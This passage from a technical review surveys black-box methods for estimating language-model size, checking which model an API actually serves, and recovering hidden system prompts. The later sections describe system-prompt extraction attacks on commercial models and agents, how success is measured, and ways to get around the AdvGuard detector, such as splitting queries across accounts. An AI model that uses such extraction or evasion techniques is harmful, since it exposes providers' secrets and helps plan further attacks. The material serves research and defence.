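*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it remembers texts that nearly every model has seen many times. The model must predict the next word after excerpts of 4 to 24 words from 37 works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Four obscure recent works provide a baseline for ordinary prediction skill. The test uses 100 excerpts from each work at each of six lengths, with five wordings of the request, for a total of 123,000 queries per model. Because the queries are short, they add up to only a few million tokens.

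Nikolić compressed the results into one score per model and fitted a curve to 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, none of which were mixture-of-experts models. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, all 19 predictions were within a factor of two. This is a better record than Li's, but the set is smaller and more uniform, and 19 successes out of 19 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%.

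A separate test checks whether one model is larger than another. It treats each text as a single observation, because a model that saw one book unusually often would have an advantage at every excerpt length. When the test found that one model was larger, it was right about 90% of the time. For closed models, which may be mixtures of experts, Nikolić reports only a lower bound on size. The bound is the higher of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest open model that the target clearly outperforms.

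The bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the study, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić argues that the curve's estimate should never exceed such a model's total size. For WizardLM-2, however, the estimate was 302 billion parameters and the true size is 176 billion, so the bound was valid only because the estimate was halved.

Filters that stop a model from reciting books would make it look smaller than it is, as would heavy specialisation in a field such as programming. Hidden reasoning before the answer could make a model look larger, so Nikolić tested only models whose reasoning can be turned off.

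The two methods can be compared on models that both papers cover:

| Model | Li, 90% interval | Nikolić, curve's estimate | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.24 to 2.5 trillion | 563 billion | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 to 3.4 trillion | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 to 6.9 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |

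No lower bound contradicts Li's intervals, but the bounds are too low to confirm them. The curve's estimates agree reasonably well with Li's for the two Claude models and much less well for the two GPT models. If the GPT models are mixtures of experts, the curve is likely to underestimate them. Among the open mixture-of-experts models, its largest underestimate was about fivefold, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. A fivefold correction would bring GPT-5.4 to about 800 billion parameters, well inside Li's interval, but would bring GPT-4.1 only to about 610 billion, just below Li's interval for that model. At least one method therefore probably has a larger error for GPT-4.1 than it had for almost any open model, though only OpenAI can determine which.

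## Testing which model an API is serving

A customer who pays for a named model cannot see which model answers. Many customers buy access through resellers and gateways that pass requests to other companies. A provider anywhere in that chain can save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a quantised one, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), in which about 46% of endpoints (each being one model as offered by one provider) failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 gave replies that matched GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model.

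An auditor can try to identify the model from a list of candidates, or test whether the API's replies follow the same distribution as those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. Identification usually takes fewer queries, but the distribution test can also detect modifications to the advertised model, such as quantisation.

### Naming a model from a list

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models give their exact version and that some name the wrong company, usually because their developers trained them on another model's outputs. A provider can also supply a false name through the system prompt. Wrong answers are still useful evidence because different models tend to give different ones.

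Pasquini and colleagues' tool, LLMmap, sends eight fixed queries. They include "Who created you?", requests that most models refuse, ethical questions with predictable answers, and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network then picks the most likely model from a list of 42. The team trained the network on replies from each model under 75 combinations of system prompt, temperature and other settings. They then tested it on settings not used in training.

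Accuracy in identifying the model was 90% with three queries and 95.3% with eight, then levelled off. By Fano's inequality, reaching 90% with three queries requires at least 1.3 bits per reply, more than 40 times the information in a reply that matches a yes/no secret 60% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, which the network confused with its fine-tuned versions.

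A network trained to choose from 42 model names outputs one of them even when the true model is not on the list. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a second version that converts the replies into a signature of 384 numbers and finds the nearest one in a database. A user can add a new model to the database without retraining the network. This version was right 91% of the time for models in its training set and 81% for models added later.

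A separate check is meant to catch models that have no signature in the database, by deciding whether the replies are too unusual to match any entry. It is right a little over 82% of the time, but when unlisted models are rare, most of its flags can be wrong. If 5 of 100 endpoints run unlisted models and the check is equally accurate on both groups, it would flag about four of those five, along with about 17 endpoints whose models are listed.

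### Testing against a reference

A two-sample test starts by assuming that the endpoint and the reference produce replies with the same probabilities. The auditor collects replies from both, measures how much the two sets differ, and flags the endpoint if the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an endpoint that matches the reference, and the auditor fixes it in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability of flagging an endpoint that differs.

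The auditor is testing a yes-or-no question, whether the API is serving the reference model, so the natural convergence curve plots the test's power (its chance of detecting a substitute) against the number of queries. Suppose the auditor gives each reply a score that averages 0 under the reference model, with a standard deviation of 1, and the endpoint's replies average 0.2. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on the average score has 41% power with 50 replies, 64% with 100, 88% with 200 and 99% with 400. An auditor who knew exactly how the substitute replied could add up log-likelihood ratios and stop early, but usually the substitute is unknown.

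In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare whole replies instead of scores. They count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, then average this count over pairs of reference replies, pairs of endpoint replies, and mixed pairs with one of each. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the sum of the two unmixed averages minus twice the mixed average. If reference pairs share 20 tokens on average, endpoint pairs 22 and mixed pairs 18, it is 20 + 22 − 36 = 6. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal, so the statistic should be close to zero. To measure how much it varies by chance, they compute it many times with both sets drawn from the reference.

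With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written). It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Complete replacement by another model was easier to detect. Even when comparing characters instead of tokens, which lowers power, the test detected every replacement except some between related Llama models, where power was about 75%.

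In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Because providers commonly serve models in 16-bit precision, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, repeated each test on ten sets of replies, and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. Eleven endpoints failed. If all 31 had matched one of the references, chance would have produced only about 0.3 failures, even if the ten repeats always agreed.

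Quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings could also cause a failure, so a failure does not prove that the provider swapped the model. The size of the statistic gives some indication of how serious the change is. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. No audit cost more than a dollar, and auditing the cheapest endpoint with all three sets of prompts cost less than two cents.

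*Real Money, Fake Models* applied both LLMmap and Gao and colleagues' test to resellers. At one reseller, the endpoints sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 failed both checks. The paper also cautions that passing the test does not certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the replies the auditor sampled.

### When a provider reroutes only some requests

A provider can make detection harder by sending only a fraction r of requests to a substitute, which Zhang and colleagues call dilution. In the scoring example, if the substitute's replies average 1, the endpoint's overall average is r. The number of replies needed to detect a shift of r grows as 1/r², and is about 8.6/r² for a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power.

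The auditor can instead look for a reply that the reference almost never gives. If the substitute gives that reply half the time, each query to the endpoint produces it with probability r/2. The chance of not seeing it in n queries is (1 − r/2)^n, which falls to 10% after about 4.6/r queries.

| Share of requests rerouted | Queries, test on the average score | Queries, search for one telltale reply |
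|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 210 | 22 |
| 10% | 860 | 45 |
| 5% | 3,400 | 91 |
| 1% | 86,000 | 460 |

The smaller budgets work only if the telltale reply is very rare from the reference model. With 45 queries, keeping the false-alarm rate to 5% requires the reference model to give that reply at most 0.11% of the time. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, the auditor needs about 2,700 replies from the reference model, none of them the telltale reply. Collecting these is easy if the reference is an open model that the auditor can run locally, but expensive if it is another paid API.

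If the reference gives the reply 5% of the time, the auditor has to count occurrences and look for an excess. At r = 10%, the rate rises only to 9.5%, which takes about 270 queries to detect. At r = 5%, detection takes about 940 queries. Halving the rerouted share multiplies the budget by 3.5, so most of the advantage over averaging is lost.

Zhang and colleagues prove that both growth rates can occur, depending on how well the telltale replies separate the models. Their test, IRIS, prompts an endpoint for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has characteristic biases that a classifier can learn from replies whose source model is known. The test needs only the text of replies, so it works on closed models as long as the auditor has one trusted endpoint.

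For pairs of commercial models that differed clearly enough, Zhang and colleagues report that detection took roughly 64 queries when 5% of traffic was rerouted, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. The number of queries is therefore proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of traffic rerouted, although all four figures are powers of two and may partly reflect which batch sizes the team tested. Detection counted as successful if a batch containing rerouted queries scored as more suspicious than a batch without them 95% of the time, which is a less demanding standard than reaching a verdict with few false alarms.

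The version of IRIS intended for real audits fixes the honest rate of telltale replies in advance, and its query budget grows as 1/r². With 80 queries and 30% of traffic rerouted, it had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs because they were too hard to tell apart.

The rate of telltale replies also gives an estimate of r. If the reference gives them 5% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and the endpoint 14% of the time, the rerouted share is (14 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 20%. Zhang and colleagues' estimates were typically within four percentage points of the true share when they had already sampled the substitute. For an unfamiliar substitute, the auditor can get a lower bound by assuming that all its replies are telltale, which in this example gives (14 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 9%.

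With IRIS, the auditor also sets the query budget before the audit begins. The auditor measures how fast the error rate falls as batches grow to up to four replies from known models, then extrapolates to estimate how many queries the required accuracy will take. On a set of related Qwen models, budgets set this way met the accuracy target for 87% of model pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of queries and the average budget was unchanged.

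### Providers that recognise an audit

All these calculations assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. A provider that recognises audit queries can send them to the advertised model and other users' requests to the substitute. If it recognises 90% of audit queries, a substitute that serves 10% of ordinary requests will serve only 1% of the auditor's. The auditor then needs ten times as many queries to search for telltale replies and a hundred times as many for a test that compares averages.

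Requests for coin flips and LLMmap's queries are both easy to spot. Pasquini and colleagues tried a defence that replaces any reply containing a model's name or a refusal with one from a randomly chosen model. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Accuracy recovered when they switched LLMmap to other kinds of question. Randomly chosen everyday prompts also worked, but took more queries. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can also fine-tune a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

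Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt about ten times, which is another pattern a provider could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once and taking them from real conversations. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 replies with a local copy of the model. The local model ranks every possible next token from most to least likely, and each reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

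The auditor then ranks the endpoint's score among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly, and a standard test measures any departure from that. If a substitute's replies contain more unlikely tokens, its ranks will bunch near the highest score. The audit takes 100 paid queries and 10,000 local replies, and works only for models whose weights the auditor can download.

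Zhu and colleagues summarise performance as the average power over all rerouted shares from 0 to 100%. Against 4-bit versions of three models, their test averaged 39%, 64% and 59%, compared with 21%, 63% and 50% for Gao and colleagues' method with the same number of paid queries. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it averaged 4.9%, no better than flagging 5% of endpoints at random. Zhu and colleagues also cite *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) as evidence that fingerprinting methods miss quantised substitutes. A change too small to detect from 100 replies may make little practical difference to a customer, but it still saves the provider money.

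Natural prompts reduce but do not eliminate the risk that a provider will recognize the test. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the substitute only for prompts where the substitute's replies would look normal.

### Differences that are harmless

A sensitive test can also flag honest providers. Hugging Face's interface omitted the space at the start of each Mistral reply, which shifted every character by one position, and Gao and colleagues' character comparison flagged the endpoint in every trial. The rate fell to 21% after Zhu and colleagues restored the space. When they compared the same models on two types of Nvidia graphics processor, the test flagged 8% to 14% of these harmless pairs, above its intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

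Providers also choose different temperatures, add default system prompts and penalise repeated words, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an endpoint as honest if any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations could explain its replies. The method relies on the fact that a new setting shifts all the replies somewhat, whereas a substitute model adds individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce at any temperature.

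The auditor runs a local copy of the advertised model over each reply and measures how improbable each token is compared with what the model would normally produce at that point. The reply's score is the sum of these differences divided by its expected variation. The auditor then picks the one temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero, which removes most of the shift caused by settings, and counts the replies that still score above 3. If scores followed a bell curve, 200 honest replies would contain about 0.3 of these on average. Mei and colleagues had to set the limit on this count at five to eight to allow for every legitimate configuration.

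They tested 26 ordinary endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and no endpoint's false-alarm rate exceeded 6.9%. To measure power, they mixed replies from real substitutes with local replies from the advertised model. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and fixed sampling settings, while long replies had up to 400 tokens and the provider's default settings. The table shows power when 10% of traffic goes to the substitute:

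| Advertised model | Substitute | Replies | 100 queries | 200 queries | 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | Short | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | Long | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Short | 26% | 42% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Long | 1% | 0% | 0% |
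| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 98% | 100% | 100% |

At 200 queries, power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. On its developer's platform, this substitution was almost undetectable in long replies even with 25% of traffic rerouted, with power of 4% at 100 queries and 7% at both 200 and 400. More queries cannot help if the mixture produces no more unusual replies than some legitimate configuration. The platform's default settings are a likely cause, since the same substitute was detectable there when the auditor fixed the settings.

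When the rerouted share r is low, API-TAIL's query budget grows faster than 1/r, even though the test counts individual unusual replies. With short replies from the Gemma substitute, halving the share from 10% to 5% took about four times as many queries for similar power (56% with 100 queries at 10%, 51% with 400 at 5%). Two of the Qwen substitutes show the same fourfold increase. This fits the earlier calculation, because honest endpoints also produce some unusual replies and the auditor has to detect an excess.

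Under the same broad definition of honesty, Mei and colleagues report that adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test both had zero power at 200 queries with 10% rerouted. Neither test was designed to allow for so many configurations, so the result reflects that allowance more than how the tests perform with known settings. But leaving out legitimate configurations can cause false positives. If the definition had excluded repetition penalties, API-TAIL would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-reply audits.

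Audits still often miss quantised models. Endpoints that used 4-bit weights passed almost every audit on short replies. On long replies, the Qwen endpoints still passed, while the Gemma endpoints failed between 2% and 53% of the time.

The power figures can be used to estimate how likely rerouting is after an audit. Suppose one endpoint in ten reroutes 10% of its traffic to the older Qwen release at the outside provider. If an endpoint passes an audit of 200 short replies, the probability that it is rerouting falls only from 10% to about 7%. If it fails, the probability rises to about 51%, assuming a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the highest observed in that setting. Passing an audit of 400 long replies lowers the probability of rerouting to below 1%. An audit of 200 replies costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU, so a second audit is usually practical.

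### Watching an endpoint for changes

An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can compare its replies with earlier ones from the same endpoint. Where the interface returns logprobs, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and compare the average logprob of each candidate token with its earlier value. They use averages because logprobs usually vary a little between identical requests. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and they say it costs a thousandth as much as existing methods. Gao and colleagues paid 14 cents for their most expensive audit on Wikipedia prompts, and a thousandth of that would be about 0.014 cents per check.

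*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) achieves a similar cost without logprobs. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied, so the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the model makes one token dominate. The auditor samples five such prompts 50 times each to set a baseline, then three times each at every check. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year, or about 0.006 cents each.

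Neither method can catch a provider that used a substitute model from the beginning, because the baseline would come from the substitute. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint. In a trial of the tied-prompt method with daily checks, a change counted only if replies stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then stayed different for at least as long. Of 93 endpoints, 53 had at least one usable prompt, and eight of those changed within 23 days.

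## Recovering hidden system prompts

A company that builds a product on a language model usually controls the model's behaviour with a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt can set the model's role, list the tools it may use and forbid certain topics. Users don't see the prompt, and companies often treat it as a trade secret. It can also help an attacker plan later attacks, because it shows when the model is supposed to refuse and which exceptions it accepts.

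Finding a system prompt by elimination would mean searching a vast set of texts. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has 6,973 tokens. Even a 1,000-token prompt would hold 3,000 bits if each token added three bits to the text before it. If this means 2^3000 equally likely texts, an attacker who gets only yes/no replies and accepts a 1% chance of error needs at least 2,969 queries, by Fano's inequality. Attackers therefore try to make the model repeat or describe its prompt.

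### A proposed minimum budget

Kaneko and Baldwin propose that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the most bits each reply can reveal about the target property and ε is the error probability the attacker accepts. They state that this holds for yes/no properties, long lists and continuous quantities, whether or not the attack is adaptive. Halving I would double the minimum, and so would reducing ε from 1% to 0.01%.

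The formula fails for yes/no properties. If every reply states the property correctly, each reply carries one bit, and one query determines the property without error. The formula, however, gives a minimum of seven queries for a 1% error and no finite number for zero error.

It also fails when replies are noisy. In the earlier example, where each reply is right 60% of the time and carries about 0.029 bits, it gives 229 queries, but taking a majority vote or stopping once one answer leads by 12 requires far fewer.

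| Target and replies, 1% error | Minimum by the formula | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no property, replies always right | 7 | 1 |
| Yes/no property, replies right 60% of the time | 229 | 131 by vote, 59 on average with early stopping |
| Prompt of 3,000 bits, yes/no replies | 7 | At least 2,969 |

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain if the error is at most ε. Kaneko and Baldwin bound that remaining uncertainty by log₂(1/ε), then treat the same quantity as the information the attacker must gain. At a 1% error, this would require the attacker to gain 6.6 bits, although an evenly balanced yes/no property contains only one bit.

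For a yes/no property, the error depends on how much the replies differ under the two possible answers. One measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio that a reply adds in favour of the true answer. In the 60% example it is 0.2 × log₂ 1.5, or 0.117 bits, four times the mutual information. An attacker who stops at 99% confidence needs 6.6 bits of this evidence, or about 57 replies. The actual average is 59 because the lead has to be a whole number. Mutual information is the wrong measure here because its total can never exceed one bit. Later replies mostly confirm an answer the attacker already thinks likely, so they add little information but still reduce the error.

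Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that a sequential test can reach their minimum number of queries. Their proof treats I as a divergence, and the formula describes early stopping well under that definition. However, their experiments estimate mutual information instead.

The formula is valid for long lists, where it follows from Fano's inequality. At a 1% error, the list must have at least 211 equally likely candidates. In the same paper, Kaneko and Baldwin derive the many-candidate version of Fano's bound, which is far more useful for system prompts because it accounts for the length of the list. For the 3,000-bit prompt, their simpler formula gives a correct but almost uninformative minimum of seven queries.

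No correction seems to have been published. Kaneko and Baldwin presented the work at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025) promoted it as a way to predict how fast any attacker could succeed. Cui, Yue and colleagues reuse the formula unchanged in *SPORE* (2026). They treat the rate at which an attack's failures decline with more queries as the number of bits leaked per query, which is unjustified if the formula is wrong.

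### What the experiments measured

Kaneko and Baldwin tested how the number of queries an attack needs varies with the bits of information each response leaks. They used seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers and recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with logits, the answer with the model's written reasoning, or all three. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

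An attack on a system prompt succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Two of the attack methods were adaptive. One adjusted the request token by token to make a compliant answer more likely, and the other used a second model to rewrite the request after each refusal. A third, fixed method sent paraphrases of a request without using the replies. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the bits per reply. The slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the fixed method. A slope of −1 means that doubling the bits per reply halves the number of queries.

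The fixed method's slopes are flat partly because it is designed to ignore logits. Revealing them adds bits to each reply but doesn't change the number of queries.

The adaptive slopes are good evidence that attackers who use richer replies need fewer queries, roughly in inverse proportion. They don't show that the formula gives a true minimum, because Kaneko and Baldwin estimated I from below, and dividing by an underestimate makes the supposed minimum too high. The slope would stay the same if every estimate were too low by the same proportion, but would change if that proportion varied between levels of disclosure.

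They also measured how much each reply revealed about whether the attack succeeded, not about the prompt's text. That choice alone could produce part of the inverse relation. The success label holds about 0.011 bits if one query in 1,000 succeeds and about 0.081 if one in 100 does. Attacks that need fewer queries would therefore show more bits even if the attacker learned nothing from earlier replies. In this simple case the slope would be about −1.2, so the effect probably doesn't explain the whole result.

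Because queries are capped, the number needed in the hardest cases is unknown. An attack that fails after 2,000 queries might have needed 2,001 or a million.

### When one attempt is enough

Attackers can extract many models' instructions much sooner. Zheng and colleagues built an automated attacker called JustAsk and tested it on 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts at each. They report that it succeeded on all 41. It needed one attempt for 35 models (85%), two or three attempts for three models, and at least four for the other three.

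An attempt can be a conversation of several queries. Attempts averaged 2.8 queries overall, 4.8 for the 12 models with private weights, and 1.3 for six community versions of open models. GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the most resistant models, required a conversation of 11 queries.

JustAsk chooses from 28 approaches that Zheng and colleagues designed by hand. It scores each approach by adding its success rate so far to a bonus of √2 × √(ln N/n), where N is the total number of attempts and n is the number with that approach. After ten attempts, an approach that worked in three of five trials scores 1.56, while one that failed its only trial scores 2.15. JustAsk therefore tries the second approach again instead of dropping it after one failure.

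Zheng and colleagues tested whether this choice helps by giving Claude Sonnet 4 a known prompt and varying the budget. To measure similarity, they converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the directions of the two lists, with 1 as the highest score.

| Attempts | Plain request | Approaches chosen at random | JustAsk's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.801 | 0.713 | 0.756 |
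| 5 | 0.800 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The plain request worked best with three attempts, but repeating it did not improve the score. Varying the approach helped with larger budgets, and JustAsk's rule reached 0.867 with half as many attempts as random choice. These scores are for the best text recovered at each budget. Identifying that text requires the original prompt, so a real attacker could choose a worse text.

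Adaptive choice also had a smaller advantage here than in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. In another test with three attempts, a fixed catalogue of requests called Raccoon scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3, while JustAsk scored 0.752. Raccoon was also well ahead on Gemini Flash and level on Claude Sonnet 4. JustAsk led only on GPT-4o, by 0.727 to 0.701. An attacker has little reason to search for another weakness if a standard request already exploits one.

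The difference between a thousand queries in one paper and about three in the other is probably due in large part to how success is defined. Kaneko and Baldwin require most of the original words in order, whereas Zheng and colleagues accept a description with a similar meaning.

### Checking a recovered prompt

Once a model has produced something that looks like a system prompt, the attacker has to decide whether it is real. Unlike someone with a candidate encryption key, they have no way to test it directly. For most of the models in Zheng and colleagues' study, verifying the prompt takes most of the effort.

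JustAsk repeats the extraction and checks whether the results agree. It measures the similarity between texts obtained with the same approach and between texts obtained with different approaches, then averages the two. An extraction counts as successful if the average is at least 0.7. Making both comparisons takes at least three extractions, two with one approach and one with another. At 2.8 queries each, that is about eight queries, two-thirds of them for checking. The reported success at the first attempt cannot account for the queries used for checking.

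Zheng and colleagues also compared some results with known prompts. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the recovered text had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. For a part of Claude Code that searches files, the similarity was 0.94 to a version others had taken from the software package. For two open-source programming tools, it was 0.87 and 0.67, the second of which is below their 0.7 threshold for agreement.

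In tests with a known prompt, agreement between extractions correlated at 0.94 with similarity to the original. This is encouraging, but agreement could track similarity closely and still be consistently higher. Claude Opus 4.5 had an agreement score of 0.874 when its prompt was unknown, but in a separate test with a known prompt and no defence, similarity to the original was 0.600. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 0.850 and 0.702. The prompts were different, so the gap does not directly measure error, but it is a reason to be careful with the 0.7 threshold.

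Agreement between extractions is misleading when they share the same error, and more repetitions don't help. A model can output rules it learned in training whenever someone asks for its system prompt, even if the prompt doesn't contain them. It may not have a system prompt at all, since developer interfaces often leave it to the customer to write one.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, where no published prompt exists, their score measures agreement between texts, not accuracy. Their results show signs of this problem. They classify 68% of the recovered texts as weak matches that give only a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. Two such texts would agree closely even if neither came from a real prompt. Eleven of the 41 models output the wrong developer's name, and six of those never produced the right one in repeated attempts.

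For a stronger check, the attacker could look for agreement on details that are hard to guess, such as tool names, numerical limits or odd wording. The attacker could also ask the underlying model the same questions without the product's system prompt. If the answers are the same, they are probably not evidence about the prompt.

### Long prompts and hidden replies

Recovering the general meaning of a long prompt is easier than recovering its working parts. For *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest had about 100 tokens and described only a role. The next levels added output formats, tools, multi-step logic and then defences, and the last consisted of real commercial prompts, some with over 4,000 tokens. A standard attack became gradually less successful from the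 first level to the last. It was also less successful when the service showed only the final answer, without the reasoning and tool calls.

Li and colleagues show that text overlap can be badly misleading. In one example, the original prompt told an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise coming events. A version that told the agent to refuse these tasks scored 0.84 on ROUGE-L, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.27. With Kaneko and Baldwin's cut-off of 0.80, the opposite instruction would count as a success and the correct one as a failure.

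A recovered system prompt can be moderately similar in meaning to the original but contain almost none of its specifics. The study that introduced the ExtraHerO attack therefore also measures the share of the original's important terms that appear in the recovered text. ExtraHerO recovered 31% of these terms from GPT-4o chatbots, although its average similarity in meaning was 75%. Another method scored 41% for similarity but recovered less than 1% of the terms.

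ExtraHerO reconstructs a prompt one part at a time and uses the gaps in its current version to choose the next query. After each round it calculates the gain, which is the number of new distinct words divided by the number already found. If a draft has 200 distinct words and the next round adds 20, the gain is 0.10. ExtraHerO stops when recent gains are all below a limit (0.15 worked best) and the suggested changes keep pointing in the same direction. If the suggested changes are stable but many new words keep appearing, it treats this as a sign that the model is making up text and starts again with a different approach.

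With this rule, the attacker can plot a convergence curve without knowing the true prompt. However, the gains also shrink when a model keeps repeating the same invented instructions, so a flat curve is evidence that the search has stopped finding new instructions, not that the recovered prompt is correct.

The hardest targets were six agents that operate a phone, browser or desktop and reveal little except their actions. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the important terms, depending on the agent, and most other methods recovered none from most agents. Li and colleagues then gave the recovered prompts to copies of the agents. Copies given prompts from the other methods often produced internal text similar to the originals' but usually failed to take the same actions.

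### Telling the model to keep the secret

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues found that this reduced the recovered text's similarity to a known prompt by only 6% on average across four models, from 0.719 to 0.676. On Claude Opus 4.5, the recovered text was slightly closer to the original with the instruction than without it. A longer defence that described the attack methods in detail reduced the average to 0.587.

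Li and colleagues found that a ban on disclosure reduced ExtraHerO's score for similarity in meaning from 81% to 73%, but reduced the share of important terms it recovered from 50% to 15%. The ban may therefore protect more than similarity scores suggest, because the attacker still learns what the product does but misses most of the specifics.

A provider can also scan replies for the prompt's text and remove it, though a filter that looks for particular words can miss a paraphrase. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, tested filtering of replies on four small open models. It reduced exact recovery from 73–95% to at most 19%, but the recovered texts still had similarity scores of 0.33 to 0.63 with the originals.

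### Detecting a series of queries

Nayan and colleagues' own defence, AdvGuard, analyses the user's queries instead of the model's replies. It first scores each query individually and blocks obvious attempts. It then links each new query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. An extraction attack that keeps rephrasing a request produces a large group of linked queries. A statistical test picks out unusually large or tightly linked groups, and a small neural network classifies each as an attack or an ordinary conversation on one subject.

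In sessions where one query in ten was an attack, AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. When Nayan and colleagues placed it in front of the four models, two adaptive attacks recovered the exact prompt at most 1% of the time. Two existing defences, one that rewrites the system prompt and another that regenerates suspicious replies, did about as well. AdvGuard has the practical advantage of needing no access to the prompt or the replies.

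Attacks are rarer in ordinary use than in the tests. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, a detector with a 3.4% false-alarm rate would flag about 34 harmless queries for every attack it caught. In many of the tests, the false-alarm rate was below 1%, which would reduce this number to fewer than 10.

The analysis of linked queries begins only when a group contains 30. JustAsk's successful conversations average fewer than three queries, and the 11-query conversation is also well short of 30, so only the first stage could stop conversations this short. By itself, that stage detected at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests, but only 69% when Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with multi-turn conversations.

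An attacker could keep a longer attack below the limit by using several accounts, a case that Nayan and colleagues exclude. At 29 related queries per account, a thousand-query attack would need 35 accounts. One account might be enough for a patient attacker, because AdvGuard clears its record at a fixed interval. If that interval were 24 hours, the attacker could send 29 queries a day and finish in 35 days.

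The tests may also overstate how easily AdvGuard detects some attacks. One attack, PLeak, develops its requests on a separate model before using them on the target. For attacks that work this way, Nayan and colleagues sent every candidate request to the defended model, including those a real attacker would have discarded without sending. An attacker who sent only the finished requests would leave a much shorter series for AdvGuard to detect.

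## Inferring statistical properties of the training data

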